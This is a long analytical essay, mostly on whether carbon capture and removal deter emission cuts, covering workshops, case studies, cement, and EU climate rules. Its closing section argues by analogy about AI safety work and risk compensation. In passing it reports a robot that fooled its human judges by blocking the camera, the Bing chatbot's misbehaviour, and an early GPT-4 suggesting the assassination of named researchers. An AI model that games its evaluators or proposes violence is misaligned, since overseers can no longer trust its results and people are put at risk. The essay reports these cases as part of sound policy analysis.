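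Company plans raise the same problem on a larger scale. By February 2024, according to Markusson and colleagues, more than half of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies had proposed, pledged or achieved net zero. Some of these pledges include a clear plan for cutting emissions, while others are little more than greenwashing. Under the 2021 net-zero standard of the Science Based Targets initiative, which approves company climate targets, most companies had to cut their emissions by at least 90% before balancing the rest with removal. Companies that adopt this standard will plan deeper cuts and less removal than others. But companies that already intend to make deep cuts are more likely to adopt it, so the difference doesn't show how the prospect of removal affects the other companies' plans.

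### Workshops with people who work on removal

McLaren, Willis and colleagues, in *Attractions of delay*, asked people who know the field how the prospect of carbon removal might deter emission cuts. In 2018 and 2019 they held nine workshops with 66 participants, including 21 academics, 15 people from industry or consultancy, 11 from campaign groups or unions, and five from policymaking bodies. Each group discussed an imagined future in which removal looked promising in 2020 and disappointed in 2030, and by 2050 it was clear how the prospect of removal had held back emission cuts. The politics of these futures varied, from a continuation of the present to authoritarian governments or a revival of free markets.

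Most participants found these futures believable. They described high-carbon industries as powerful and keen to find loopholes that would protect their assets. Several distrusted carbon markets, and one expected banks to employ people just to look for ways around the rules. Another described a stand-off in which industry leaves the government to pay for removal and the government says it has no money. Participants also thought that models could make a cheap future technology look like a fact because the numbers came from a computer.

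Some participants objected, especially early in the sessions, often arguing that the world needs both removal and emission cuts, so it will get both. This confuses what the world needs with what governments will do, and *Beyond ‘doing both’* criticises the slogan of doing both for not explaining how to achieve either. Another argument was that removal is too small and expensive to displace many emission cuts, which is true of existing machines but not of promised removal.

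One group argued that exaggerated promises can't last because analysts and investors eventually check the numbers. A participant thought this would take less than 15 years. The history of carbon capture gives this some support. Between 2009 and 2021, the IEA greatly reduced its expectations for power stations with capture, though a company can build many coal plants in twelve years.

The most serious objection was that governments and companies have many other reasons to delay. One participant asked whether Donald Trump needed an excuse to do nothing about climate change. If a politician would have blocked the same policy anyway, the promise of removal didn't prevent any emission cuts. McLaren and colleagues reply that anyone who blames delay on everything except removal should explain why promises of removal would be uniquely harmless. That is a fair reason to expect some effect, but it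 doesn't help estimate the size, which could be tiny compared with the effects of other causes.

The workshops can't settle whether deterrence happens, because it happened in every scenario participants were given. Some sceptics came to accept the idea during the sessions, but they had spent that time explaining how it might work. McLaren and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that participants had ample opportunity to challenge the scenarios. They also suspect that their mostly male, white and highly educated participants were more sceptical than a more diverse group would have been.

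McLaren and colleagues go further and treat the objections as "itself an indicator of the prevalence of the problem", arguing that denying the risk may make deterrence easier. They ask whether this amounts to witch-hunting, since it could make their theory impossible to disprove. They still conclude that denial might have this effect, but do not claim that any participant showed it personally. Their worry is justified, because the workshops can't test the theory if agreement and disagreement both count in its favour.

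The discussions were more useful as a source of predictions that researchers can check against contracts and storage records. Participants expected the most exaggerated promises about methods that need little money up front or whose results are hard to measure. They also expected operators of expensive equipment to sell captured CO2 for oil recovery or synthetic fuel instead of storing it. The second prediction fits the record of carbon capture, since most captured CO2 goes to oil recovery.

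Nearly 48% of experts surveyed by the Institute for Policy Integrity believed that efforts to cut emissions would be significantly greater if widespread carbon removal did not become viable by 2075. Hiar (2024), in *Carbon removal experts*, reported what appears to be the same survey as a warning that the technology could discourage emission cuts. But according to the institute, the result could mean either that removal would weaken efforts society ought to make or that it would replace the most expensive cuts with something cheaper. The experts could also only guess, because the question concerns decisions over the next fifty years.

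### Case studies

Markusson and colleagues introduce a set of European case studies of how carbon removal affects real industries and policies. One, by Stanley, found that more accurate measurement of forest carbon let landowners sell more offsets, although the trees absorbed no more CO2. If the buyers use those offsets instead of cutting their own emissions, total emissions rise. This is one of the more concrete accounts of how removal could deter emission cuts. Measuring the effect would also require knowing how much the buyers would have cut without the offsets.

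Price and colleagues studied the British market for biochar offsets. A large market has not developed so far because there are no agreed standards for measuring the stored carbon, so few companies can be using these offsets in place of emission cuts. They worry instead that companies and governments will do less to cut emissions now because they expect cheap offsets later.

Markusson and colleagues conclude that, across the cases, promoting removal systematically reduces the pressure to cut emissions "or introduces risks of this happening". The cases mostly support the second claim, which is much weaker than the first.

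It is hard to tell from a single case whether the prospect of carbon removal reduces emission cuts. In 2024, for example, Danish politicians agreed to tax livestock emissions from 2030, in a deal that also set aside money for biochar. The prospect of biochar may have helped farmers win a lower tax, or it may have helped persuade them to accept a tax at all. The events fit both explanations, which have opposite implications for emissions.

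Markusson and colleagues argue that deterrence is a structural phenomenon that researchers can't easily isolate as a single piece of evidence. They want research to shift from whether it exists to how to recognise and prevent it. Removal does affect policy together with lobbying, markets and much else, but economists regularly estimate the effect of one policy, such as a carbon tax, while many other things are changing. It also seems too early to stop asking whether deterrence happens when nobody knows if it affects a large share of emission cuts or almost none. Even Carbon Gap (2023), which promotes carbon removal, accepts that presenting it as a complete solution could make people complacent, but considers this risk difficult to quantify.

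### What would show displacement

The best opportunities to test this effect arise when a rule makes removal available to some companies but not to similar ones. Suppose a regulator lets steelmakers, but not cement makers, count future removal towards their climate targets. The table shows each industry's planned annual emission cuts for 2035, in millions of tonnes of CO2.

| Industry | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
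|---|---|---|---|
| Steel (may count removal) | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Cement (may not) | 38 | 36 | −2 |

Cement makers' emission cuts presumably fell because of something that affected both industries, such as higher interest rates. Subtracting that fall from the fall in steel leaves 8 million tonnes of cuts that steelmakers gave up because of the rule. If they were counting on 20 million tonnes of removal, each promised tonne displaced 0.4 tonnes of cuts. In that case, the promise raises net emissions only if less than 40% of the removal happens.

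This calculation assumes that without the rule, plans in the two industries would have changed by the same amount. That may be wrong, because regulators tend to give flexibility to the industries that lobby hardest or face the most expensive cuts. Researchers can check whether plans in the two industries changed by similar amounts in earlier years. A rule that applied only to factories above a certain size would allow a better comparison, since factories just above and just below the limit should be similar.

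Governments are harder to compare because there are few of them and they differ in many ways. Researchers could run an experiment with officials instead of voters, giving some a briefing with removal in the scenarios and others the same briefing without it, then asking each to recommend a target for 2035. The officials would know that their answers had no consequences, but they would be the kind of people who make such decisions. Internal documents could provide stronger evidence about a particular decision. If they showed that a ministry weakened a draft target soon after its modellers added removal, and that officials gave this as the reason, that would be a well-documented case of displacement.

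Researchers could also study what companies do when they lose carbon removal they had counted on. If a supplier goes bankrupt and its customer then speeds up its emission cuts, the promised removal was probably displacing those cuts. If the customer does nothing, the promise may have displaced no cuts, or the customer may have cared only about appearing to act. A supplier's bankruptcy is a better test than a customer's cancellation, because a customer that is short of money may both cancel its removal contract and postpone its emission cuts.

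## When carbon capture and removal add to emission cuts

Carbon capture can't displace a cleaner way of making something if no cleaner way is ready. That is the best reply to step 2 of the delay argument, and it applies most clearly to cement. The separate defence of carbon removal is that the world can't reach net zero or reverse an overshoot without it. But most capture projects running today are at gas processing plants, where neither defence applies. Whether capture and removal add to emission cuts therefore depends a good deal on where governments use them and under what rules.

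### Cement and other hard cases

To make cement, manufacturers heat limestone to about 900 °C, at which point it splits into lime and CO2:

CaCO₃ → CaO + CO₂

Pure limestone loses 44% of its weight as CO2 when heated in a kiln. Making a tonne of clinker, the hard lumps that manufacturers grind into cement, releases roughly half a tonne of CO2 from limestone. Burning fuel to heat the kiln typically adds about 0.3 tonnes, and switching to clean electricity would avoid only that part. Cement causes around 7% of the world's emissions, and the IEA calls CCS "virtually the only technology" that can cut cement emissions significantly, according to Gabbatiss.

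As partial alternatives, builders can use less concrete, and manufacturers can replace some of the clinker with clay or slag. Andrew Reid of IEEFA, the think tank that published the low capture rates, calls the alternatives for cement and chemicals "nascent and expensive" and says any investment in CCS should probably go to those industries. Andrew Boswell, who challenged the Net Zero Teesside gas plant in court, also accepts there may be a case for capture in cement, lime and waste, though he considers it unproven.

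The inequality for judging a fix that extends a technology's life, where *a* is the harm that the replacement would cause, shows why cement differs from coal power. If an ordinary kiln would replace an old one, *a* equals *h*, so the left side is negative and capture helps however long it keeps the kiln running. If capture removes 90% of a kiln's emissions, the extra years do harm only once a replacement would emit less than a tenth as much as an ordinary kiln. Cement made with emissions that low could come one day, but it is not yet sold in large amounts.

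The environmental groups Bellona and E3G rank the uses of carbon capture on a "CCS ladder". Cement and lime production are at the top, with the highest "climate value", while power stations have "low and decreasing value" because wind and solar power keep getting cheaper. Heavy industry accounts for less than 10% of announced capture capacity, whereas in the IEA's net-zero scenario, industry supplies 60% of the CO2 captured in 2050.

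Britain has a similar mismatch. The government has committed up to £21.7 billion over 25 years to its first CCS projects, which include gas power and hydrogen made from gas. In early 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned that this approach did not direct support to the sectors that would need it most, such as cement. The government's climate advisers expect about 60% of the CO2 captured in 2050 to come from gas power stations and fuel production. They have lowered the capture capacity they recommend for power and industry from 46 to 41 million tonnes a year, partly because they now see more ways to cut emissions without capture. The list of hard cases gets shorter over time, so a ranking of sectors made today may justify too much capture in 2040.

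### The cost of relying on capture

The 2023 Oxford working paper that found no fall in the cost of CCS also compared two routes to net zero, according to Gabbatiss. The route with little CCS cost around $1 trillion a year less than the route with a lot, a saving of a little under 1% of the world's economic output. The researchers still thought CCS "likely necessary" for cement and chemicals, so the cheaper route included some.

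Jennifer Roberts, of the UK Carbon Capture and Storage Research Centre, says IPCC modelling shows that reaching net zero without any CCS would be "far more expensive, disruptive and potentially out of reach". This is compatible with the Oxford result, because limited use of CCS may save money even if extensive use wastes it. Factories with few alternatives can use the first few hundred million tonnes of capture, while later tonnes have to compete with wind and solar power.

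By this comparison, a government choosing the high-CCS route would pay more even if everything worked, and would also risk capture falling short. The cost gap would narrow if standard designs made CCS cheaper. Both routes reach net zero, so the comparison is not direct evidence of delay.

### Why removal has to start early

Some emissions, such as methane from cattle, nitrous oxide from fertiliser and CO2 from long flights, will probably continue after every reasonable cut, and only removal can balance them. Reversing an overshoot of a temperature target could take much more removal. *How to avoid carbon removal delaying emissions reductions* (Höglund, Mitchell-Larson and Delerce, 2023) estimates that lowering the global temperature by 0.1 °C would require removing about 222 billion tonnes of CO2, or roughly five years of today's emissions.

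They argue that companies have to start building now. To reach 1.5 billion tonnes of removal a year, companies would have to open one plant a week for 28 years, each removing a million tonnes a year. If they started ten years later with the same deadline, they would have to open about three plants every two weeks. Growth simulations by Zurbriggen and colleagues support this, since early capacity mattered far more in them than promises of later demand. A government that waits until it has made all the cheap emission cuts may not have removal available when it needs it.

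Höglund and colleagues add that fear of mitigation deterrence could itself hold removal back while emission cuts also fail, which would be "removal deterrence". This is possible, but it has the same weakness as mitigation deterrence, because nobody knows how much removal companies would have built without the fear. Höglund and colleagues also report that the market for durable removal lacked buyers in 2023 and that high prices were a barrier. Cost seems more likely to have held removal back than the worries of academics and campaigners.

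The need for removal justifies building only enough to balance emissions that are really hard to avoid, and perhaps more later to lower the temperature, but not the 12 billion tonnes a year that long-term national strategies leave to be removed in 2050.

### Whether capture wins over producers and workers

Some defenders of carbon capture argue that oil companies and their workers may stop fighting climate policy if they can see a future for themselves in burying CO2. Roberts points out that these companies have the workforce and the experience of large underground projects that CCS needs. In Britain, Conservative and Labour governments have both funded CCS, and the oil and gas trade body Offshore Energies UK wants the country to keep up the pace. But it is much easier for an oil company to support payments for capture than to accept limits on oil.

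The best example for the argument is the US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. It passed the Senate by a single vote, with the support of Joe Manchin, a senator from the coal state of West Virginia who had long favoured carbon capture. The act raised the 45Q tax credit for capture and also paid for wind power, solar power and electric cars. If capture won Manchin's vote, it helped to cut emissions far beyond the capture projects. But Manchin also obtained concessions on oil and gas leasing, so capture may not have been decisive. In July 2025 Congress cut short the wind and solar tax credits that capture may have helped to pass, but kept 45Q and raised its rate for oil recovery.

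Norway, which defenders of carbon capture sometimes cite as a model, is a large oil producer with both a carbon tax and a long record of storage. There is little sign that acceptance of the tax depended on storage, and the tax came five years before injection began at Sleipner. Saudi Arabia also did not accept wording about relying less on fossil fuels, despite the large capture target in the COP31 draft.

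Fossil fuel companies' low spending on CCS also counts against the argument. According to a 2021 study co-written by the CCS researcher Stuart Haszeldine, they had invested relatively little in it, even compared with renewables and nature-based projects.

This evidence is limited to a few cases and the opinions of people who work on CCS. A better test would compare how legislators from coal and oil districts vote on similar climate bills with and without money for capture. Until someone does this, the argument supports including capture in a bill that also limits emissions, but gives little support for accepting capture in place of the limits.

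### What "we need to do both" leaves out

Supporters of carbon removal often say the world needs both removal and emission cuts. In *Beyond 'doing both'*, Nils Markusson and two co-authors object that this does not specify how much of each is needed. A country that cuts emissions by 95 units and removes 5 is doing both, and so is one that cuts 60 and removes 40.

They sort such statements into four kinds, from the least to the most careful: using removal to buy time, just doing both removal and emission cuts, doing both with "rapid and deep" cuts, and putting cuts first. In one of their examples of "just do both", Carbonfuture, a company that runs a market for removal, compares cutting emissions to turning off a tap and removal to unplugging the drain. The comparison omits the sizes of the tap and the drain. Fossil fuels add roughly 19,000 times as much CO2 each year as the newer removal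 methods take out.

Even "emissions reductions first" doesn't specify how far emissions should be cut before removal takes over. *Beyond 'doing both'* recommends giving amounts, dates and sectors, and praises the Club of Rome's statement that unabated coal has to end by 2050 while oil and unabated gas fall by 60–90%. It also accepts that the world could end up with too little removal, and that some exaggeration is "virtually unavoidable" when people promote a new technology.

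The objection is right, but better wording probably won't change much on its own. In experiments with the public, balanced messages about removal had little effect on support for emission cuts, and the people who decide on power stations and steelworks respond to laws and prices. Markusson and his co-authors agree that wording isn't enough and also want governments to regulate removal and set separate targets.

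### Rules that could make a fix additional

Separate targets for emission cuts and removal prevent step 2 because they stop a government from using extra removal to excuse missing cuts. Suppose two countries each emit 100 units today and aim for net emissions of 10 in 2040. The first has only the net target and plans a lot of removal. The second has the same net target, but also limits its emissions to 12 units and requires at least 2 units of removal.

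| | Emissions | Planned removal | Net emissions if removal delivers | Net emissions if half of it delivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net target only | 25 | 15 | 10 | 17.5 |
| Separate targets | 12 | 2 | 10 | 11 |

The rule can fail from the outset if a government that expects cheap removal sets a limit of 25 units instead of 12, because the displacement is then part of the target. Separate targets would at least make this visible. Höglund and colleagues recommend fixed targets only for the short and medium term, since nobody knows what cuts and removal will each cost by mid-century. For later dates, they advise countries to plan on a limited amount of removal. They also want short-term emission targets based on the remaining carbon budget. This is the most direct answer to step 4 because it stops governments from leaving the cuts until the end.

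**Limits on offsetting** also block step 2 for companies. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch wants a complete ban on using removal to offset emissions. That would stop an airline from buying credits instead of cutting its emissions, but it would also take away many of the buyers that the young removal industry needs. At net zero, removal has to balance any remaining emissions, so under a ban governments would probably have to buy the removal.

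A milder version is the like-for-like rule, under which a company can offset fossil CO2 only with permanent storage. New forests could still offset the clearing of old ones. The rule also blocks part of step 3, since a fire can't undo permanent storage, and the high price of that storage discourages companies from relying on it. The price may still be too low to deter some uses. Höglund and colleagues calculate that if permanent removal cost $200 a tonne, offsetting a litre of petrol would add about 50 cents, roughly a quarter of the pump price in many European countries. Plenty of drivers might pay that to keep a petrol car. Even if every tonne of removal were real, their cars would use up scarce removal that cement makers or airlines needed more.

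**Storage duties on producers** would require companies that sell coal, oil and gas to store a rising share of the carbon in those fuels. Suppose the share is 10% in 2030, 50% in 2040 and 100% in 2050, and storing a tonne of CO2 costs $100. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 430 kg of CO2, so the duty would add about $4 to the cost of a barrel in 2030 and $43 in 2050. Höglund and colleagues mention a full version, called a carbon takeback obligation, as a way to avoid disputes over which uses of fossil fuel are essential.

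The duty changes step 1, because a producer can no longer stay in business on the promise of storage alone. It also makes the producer pay for the shortfall in step 3, if the government enforces the duty. At Gorgon, Chevron kept exporting gas while it missed the storage target in its permit. A storage duty would fail in the same way if governments let companies keep selling fuel after they fell behind. The EU's 2024 Net-Zero Industry Act is a small step towards such a duty. It requires oil and gas producers to help provide 50 million tonnes a year of injection capacity by 2030, but it does not require them to fill that capacity.

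**Paying only for stored tonnes** protects public money from step 3. Under this rule, the US Department of Energy would not have paid to design coal projects that nobody built. But developers may not be able to borrow enough to build a plant that earns nothing until it works, which could leave too little capture or removal when it is needed. Payment by the tonne also rewards the CO2 stored, which can exceed the CO2 kept out of the air. It doesn't stop a government from counting on tonnes long before anyone has stored them, either.

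### The EU's 2040 target

The European Union is now writing rules of this kind. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/667* (2026) sets a binding target to cut net emissions by 90% from their 1990 level by 2040. It entered into force on 7 April 2026, according to Carbon Gap's *2040 target*. From 2036, credits from projects abroad may supply up to five percentage points of that cut, so the domestic cut must be at least 85%.

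The regulation gives priority to domestic emission cuts, but it sets no separate targets for cuts and removal. The EU's 2030 target counts at most 225 million tonnes of removal, while the 2040 target has no such limit. Oeko-Institut's *EU Climate Target 2040* examined an earlier draft that allowed three percentage points of foreign credits, and found that emissions before subtracting removal could be only 80% below the 1990 level. With five points of credits and the same amount of removal, they would be about 78% below.

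The regulation also allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose lowering the 2040 target if forests and other natural sinks absorb less than planned. The reduction can be no larger than the shortfall, and the Commission must ensure that other sectors don't have to make up the difference. The EU may therefore weaken its target instead of cutting other emissions faster. This is somewhat fair, because farmers and foresters can't control droughts or fires, but it allows steps 2 and 3 to happen together.

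Machines and bioenergy plants come under a different law, the Emissions Trading System, which covers around 40% of EU emissions. Companies need an allowance for every tonne they emit, and the cap on the total number of allowances falls each year. At the current rate it would reach zero around 2040. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed slowing the decline and adding permanent removal to the system. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) explains that 250 million tonnes of removal will give industry "more breathing space", because the EU can then issue more allowances.

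The Commission itself gives removal as the reason for allowing more emissions, which is unusually direct evidence for step 2, but it may not be the real reason. Dwyer's *Q&A* for Carbon Brief (2026) reports that ten governments had called the trading system an "existential risk" to important industries, and that Italy had wanted to suspend it. Without removal, the Commission might have proposed more allowances with nothing to balance them. The environmental group WWF estimates that the whole proposal would allow an extra 2 billion tonnes of emissions, and the Green politician Michael Bloss puts it at 1.4 billion. The 250 million tonnes linked to removal are less than a fifth of either figure.

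Under the plan, the Commission would act as a public buyer of carbon removal. According to ICAP, a partnership of governments with carbon markets, it would auction 250 million extra allowances between 2031 and 2040 and could spend the proceeds only on certified removal from direct air capture or from bioenergy and similar plants that store their carbon dioxide. Carbon Gap's *Reaction Paper* (2026) welcomes this design but points out that the proposal requires the Commission to auction 250 million allowances, not to buy 250 million tonnes of removal.

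The difference could be large because removal is expensive. The proposal adds 10 million allowances to help cover the price gap, so the sale of 260 million allowances has to pay for 250 million tonnes of removal. On average, the Commission can therefore pay only 4% more for a tonne of removal than an allowance sells for. If allowances sold for €100 and removal cost €200 a tonne, the money would buy 130 million tonnes, leaving 120 million tonnes of extra emissions with no removal to balance them. If the Commission didn't auction the allowances for removal at all, they would return to the general market, which could add as much as 250 million tonnes of emissions.

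The Commission's stated safeguards are mainly a limit on the quantity, certification of each project and liability if stored CO2 escapes. These protect against poor-quality removal, but not against the possibility that promised removal never happens. The proposal already contains a better safeguard for foreign credits. If good credits prove unavailable, the cap would fall faster from 2036. Carbon Gap wants a similar rule for removal, with a review in 2034, so that emissions would be cut further if removal fell short.

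It isn't clear that the plan will produce much removal either. Grey (2026), in *What the EU ETS proposal means for carbon removal*, calls it the biggest demand signal so far, but reports that the durable removal industry has delivered just over 1.6 million tonnes. The plan would need about 150 times that amount in ten years. Ottmar Edenhofer, director of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, thinks the plan gives investors a credible framework, but Brazzola, Tenkhoff and Sultani (2026), in *Die Integration der CO2-Entnahme in den Emissionshandel der EU*, conclude that it offers too little incentive to scale up the technology. If they are right, Europe could get the extra emissions without much of the removal.

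The plan is not yet law. Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reported in November on a leaked compromise that would shield industry further from carbon costs. In December the European Parliament's environment committee voted 54 to 31 for a faster decline in the cap than the Commission had proposed, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back stricter carbon trading rules, split with Commission's vision for 2030* (2026). The committee's yearly reductions add up to about 30% of the system's baseline over 2031–2040, compared with 27% in the Commission's version. The full Parliament still has to vote and then agree the final text with national governments, which had aimed for a deal by early 2027.

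## The argument that AI safety measures extend reliance on AI

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) similarly argue that safety work, by making an AI system better behaved, also makes it more useful and acceptable, so companies deploy it more widely and build stronger systems sooner. Much of this work aims to improve alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what its developers intend. Several of these writers study AI safety themselves and want more of it. They rely on game theory, thought experiments and a few anecdotes, not on measurements of how much safety work has increased the use of AI.

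The basic worry is that a safety measure could increase total harm by leading people to use AI more. If a measure halves the harm an AI system does per task, and customers then use the system for three times as many tasks, total harm rises by half. Whether that is a bad outcome depends on what the extra tasks are worth and how people would otherwise have done them.

Critics and supporters largely agree that alignment makes AI more useful. The forum essay *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* presents this as a selling point and compares alignment to renewable energy, which also looked like a burden before it became a competitive advantage. But some safety work has little commercial value. A commenter in the online discussion *ceselder's Shortform* doubts that companies earn more from research on how models work internally or on how to prevent them from scheming against their developers.

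### Four ways that alignment work can backfire

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), written for governments and foundations that might fund alignment work, describes four ways such work could increase the risk of large accidents or misuse.

Guest and colleagues call the first the relative progress problem. Safeguards need to keep up with what AI systems can do, and some alignment work may speed up the systems more than the safeguards. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on people's ratings of its answers, a method that can teach a model both to refuse harmful requests and to be more helpful. A more helpful model attracts more paying customers, whose money helps to train the next model, and it can also help engineers with AI research. Alignment researchers may also make discoveries that help people build stronger models, but Guest and colleagues expect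 this effect to be small because so many people are already trying to build them.

Truthfulness shows how hard it is to separate progress in safety from progress in general capability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) points out that a more truthful model might be more accurate, more honest or better at judging how sure it should be. Greater accuracy makes a model more capable in general, so safety researchers would do better to work on the other two. *Safetywashing* (2024) likewise argues that developers shouldn't claim to have improved safety unless they have improved it more than general progress in AI would have anyway.

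Faster AI development also reduces the help that safety researchers get from AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if companies develop AI twice as fast, each generation of models is available for safety research for only half as long before a stronger one replaces it. A country or company that relies on safety research to make racing acceptable therefore reduces that research by racing.

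The second problem is false security. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, and the people judging it thought it had succeeded. Alignment work could similarly mislead the people who decide whether to release an AI system. It could also fix today's systems with methods that will fail on stronger ones. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have benefited from Microsoft not making more use of existing methods on its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, because the chatbot's blatant misbehaviour did little harm and made more people aware of the problem. This is plausible, but it is one case, and it is hard to know what the extra awareness achieved.

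Alignment can also be a problem when the people an AI system obeys have bad intentions. A totalitarian government could use a well-aligned system for mass surveillance, and better alignment would make the system more useful to it. Alignment usually makes a public chatbot less useful for causing harm, because the developer wants it to refuse harmful requests. But this depends on what the developer has trained the model to do. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be helpful and only later to be harmless. A tester who posed as an opponent of AI reported that the early version suggested assassinating leading AI researchers and named them.

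Guest and colleagues still call alignment work "extremely valuable". They expect that funders can limit these problems by favouring work that reduces large risks over work that mainly makes AI more useful. They also recommend outside audits and keeping the ability to withdraw a system after its release. They don't estimate how large the problems are, so both their worry and their optimism are judgements.

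### The dangerous valley

The remaining problem on Guest and colleagues' list is the most precise version of this argument. They call it the dangerous valley, a range of risk in which a system is safe enough for its developer to deploy but not safe enough for society to benefit.

Suppose deploying a system is worth 1 unit to the developer and 1 to society as a whole. An accident would cause a loss of 20 units for the developer and 200 for society. If the chance of an accident is *p*, the expected value of deployment is 1 − 20*p* for the developer and 1 − 200*p* for society.

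| Chance of an accident | Developer's expected result if it deploys | Developer's choice | Society's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | Holds back | 0 |
| 4% | 0.2 | Deploys | −7 |
| 3% | 0.4 | Deploys | −5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | Deploys | −1 |
| 0.2% | 0.96 | Deploys | 0.6 |

The developer deploys the system once its risk is below 5%, but society benefits from deployment only if the risk is below 0.5%. Safety work that lowers the risk from 10% to 3% therefore leads the developer to deploy, which leaves society 5 units worse off even though the system is much safer.

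Further safety work that lowers the risk from 3% to 1% improves society's result by 4 units, and getting the risk below 0.5% makes deployment worthwhile. The example is an argument against stopping halfway, and it would be a reason to avoid safety work only if nobody could expect to get the risk below 0.5%.

It also depends on the developer not deploying at a 10% risk. If the developer would have deployed anyway, society's expected result is −19, and lowering the risk to 3% raises it by 14 units. Guest and colleagues assume that the developer estimates the risk fairly accurately, but a developer that thought a 10% risk was 2% would deploy.

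Competition could lead to the same decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build very powerful AI in which a catastrophe would hit every developer, whoever caused it. If a rival is going to deploy an equally dangerous system, a developer that holds back gives up the gain of 1 from deploying and is still exposed to the loss of 20 from a catastrophe. The shared risk then deters nobody, so safety work can't lead developers to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back.

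The valley exists because other people bear most of the harm from an accident. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) finds a similar problem in an economic model where AI agents divert resources from the work their owners want done. Each investor considers its own exposure to a shared loss but treats the probability of that loss as fixed, even though it depends on everyone's combined investment. As a result, investors may collectively invest too much in AI.

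Policies can close the gap by raising the developer's share of the losses or reducing its share of the gains. In the example, a law that made the developer pay the full 200 for an accident would lower its threshold to 0.5%, the same as society's, if it could afford to pay. Guest and colleagues mention a "windfall clause", under which developers would share very large profits. If the developer kept only a tenth of its gain, its threshold would also fall to 0.5%. They also suggest that governments license risky systems, which could stop a deployment directly. These measures change who decides or who pays, and none requires reducing alignment work.

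Guest and colleagues class the valley as a case of risk compensation, and cite Reynolds, who has examined the same idea in climate policy.

### When competition uses up a safety gain

A company that has decided to deploy an AI system still has to choose how powerful to make it. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, present a model of that choice. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, explains it in a post. The model makes these assumptions:

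- Companies compete to build a technology that could cause a disaster.
- Each company chooses a combination of safety and performance. With a given state of knowledge, more of one means less of the other.
- If there is no disaster, a company with a better-performing system earns more.
- When researchers make a safety breakthrough, every company learns of it and can build a system with the same performance more safely.

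After a safety breakthrough, AI companies can keep the same performance and be safer, or take more risk to outcompete their rivals. Suppose each unit of performance adds 1 percentage point of risk, and a company chooses 10 units, for a risk of 10%. A breakthrough then halves the risk per unit. The company's risk falls to 5% if it stays at 10 units, but returns to 10% if competition drives it up to 20.

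In the model, competition can fully cancel a safety gain in this way, unless companies reach a level where more performance is too expensive. If that limit were 12 units in the example, the risk after the breakthrough could not exceed 6%. A company that cares little about safety may already be at the limit, so it keeps the full reduction in risk, while a more careful company has room to increase performance and offset the gain. Small safety improvements may therefore do the most good at the most reckless companies. The valley has the same implication, since safety work there helps most when the developer would have deployed anyway.

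The model gives much less support to the stronger claim that safety research increases risk. Total risk can end up higher than before the breakthrough, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation calls this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Society may also benefit from more capable systems when a safety gain turns into performance. However, the model leaves out the possibility that safety research raises the limit on performance.

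These results depend heavily on the modeller's assumptions about competition. *Information in risky technology races*, a post about a related model, warns against "updating too strongly on any specific model (including our own!)". In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study how the price of computing power affects safety spending, using another variant in which developers divide their spending between safety and performance.

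*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a newer model of when companies would slow down without a government making them. Two companies each choose how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the leading company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

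Suppose both companies' profits grow by 10% a year if they race at full speed, and safety advances at half that speed. If they keep pace with safety instead, their profits grow by 5% a year without any risk. Racing then pays both of them better only if the chance of disaster is less than about 5% a year. In general, the threshold is

(1 − *g*) × *k*,

where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed and *k* is the growth in profits from racing.

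Safety work can encourage either restraint or racing. If research raises safety progress to 80% of full speed, the threshold falls to 2%, so keeping pace becomes the better choice over a wider range of risks. But if safety still advances at half speed and a new measure cuts the yearly chance of disaster under racing from 6% to 3%, racing becomes the better choice. If the companies then race, the actual risk rises from zero to 3% a year, much as in the dangerous valley.

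The companies' actual choices are harder to predict, because each may race if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing with keeping pace and find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, both can be stable at intermediate risks, and only keeping pace is stable when the risk is high. Even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out racing. Keeping pace is also harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress from each other. The model contradicts *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* on whether a high shared risk holds companies back. Safety work can backfire through the valley only if a high shared risk does hold them back.

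Badly placed safety rules can cause a similar problem. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that makes a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. If a regulator sets a weak safety minimum only for the second company, the first can spend less on safety and leave the second to meet the minimum. The final product can then be less safe than it would be without the rule.

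### The argument that safety leads to a worse failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures could be dangerous even without competition. They ask readers to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from eventually falling, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a fatal accident. Their argument about AI has four premises:

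1. A safety failure is certain to happen. (They suggest counting as a failure any event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because seemingly sound reasoning leads to a very implausible conclusion. They don't apply the argument to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because these precautions don't obviously make the instruments more dangerous over time. The inequality for judging fixes that prolong a technology's use was based on the technology doing the same harm every year, whereas in this argument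 each extra year makes the eventual harm worse.

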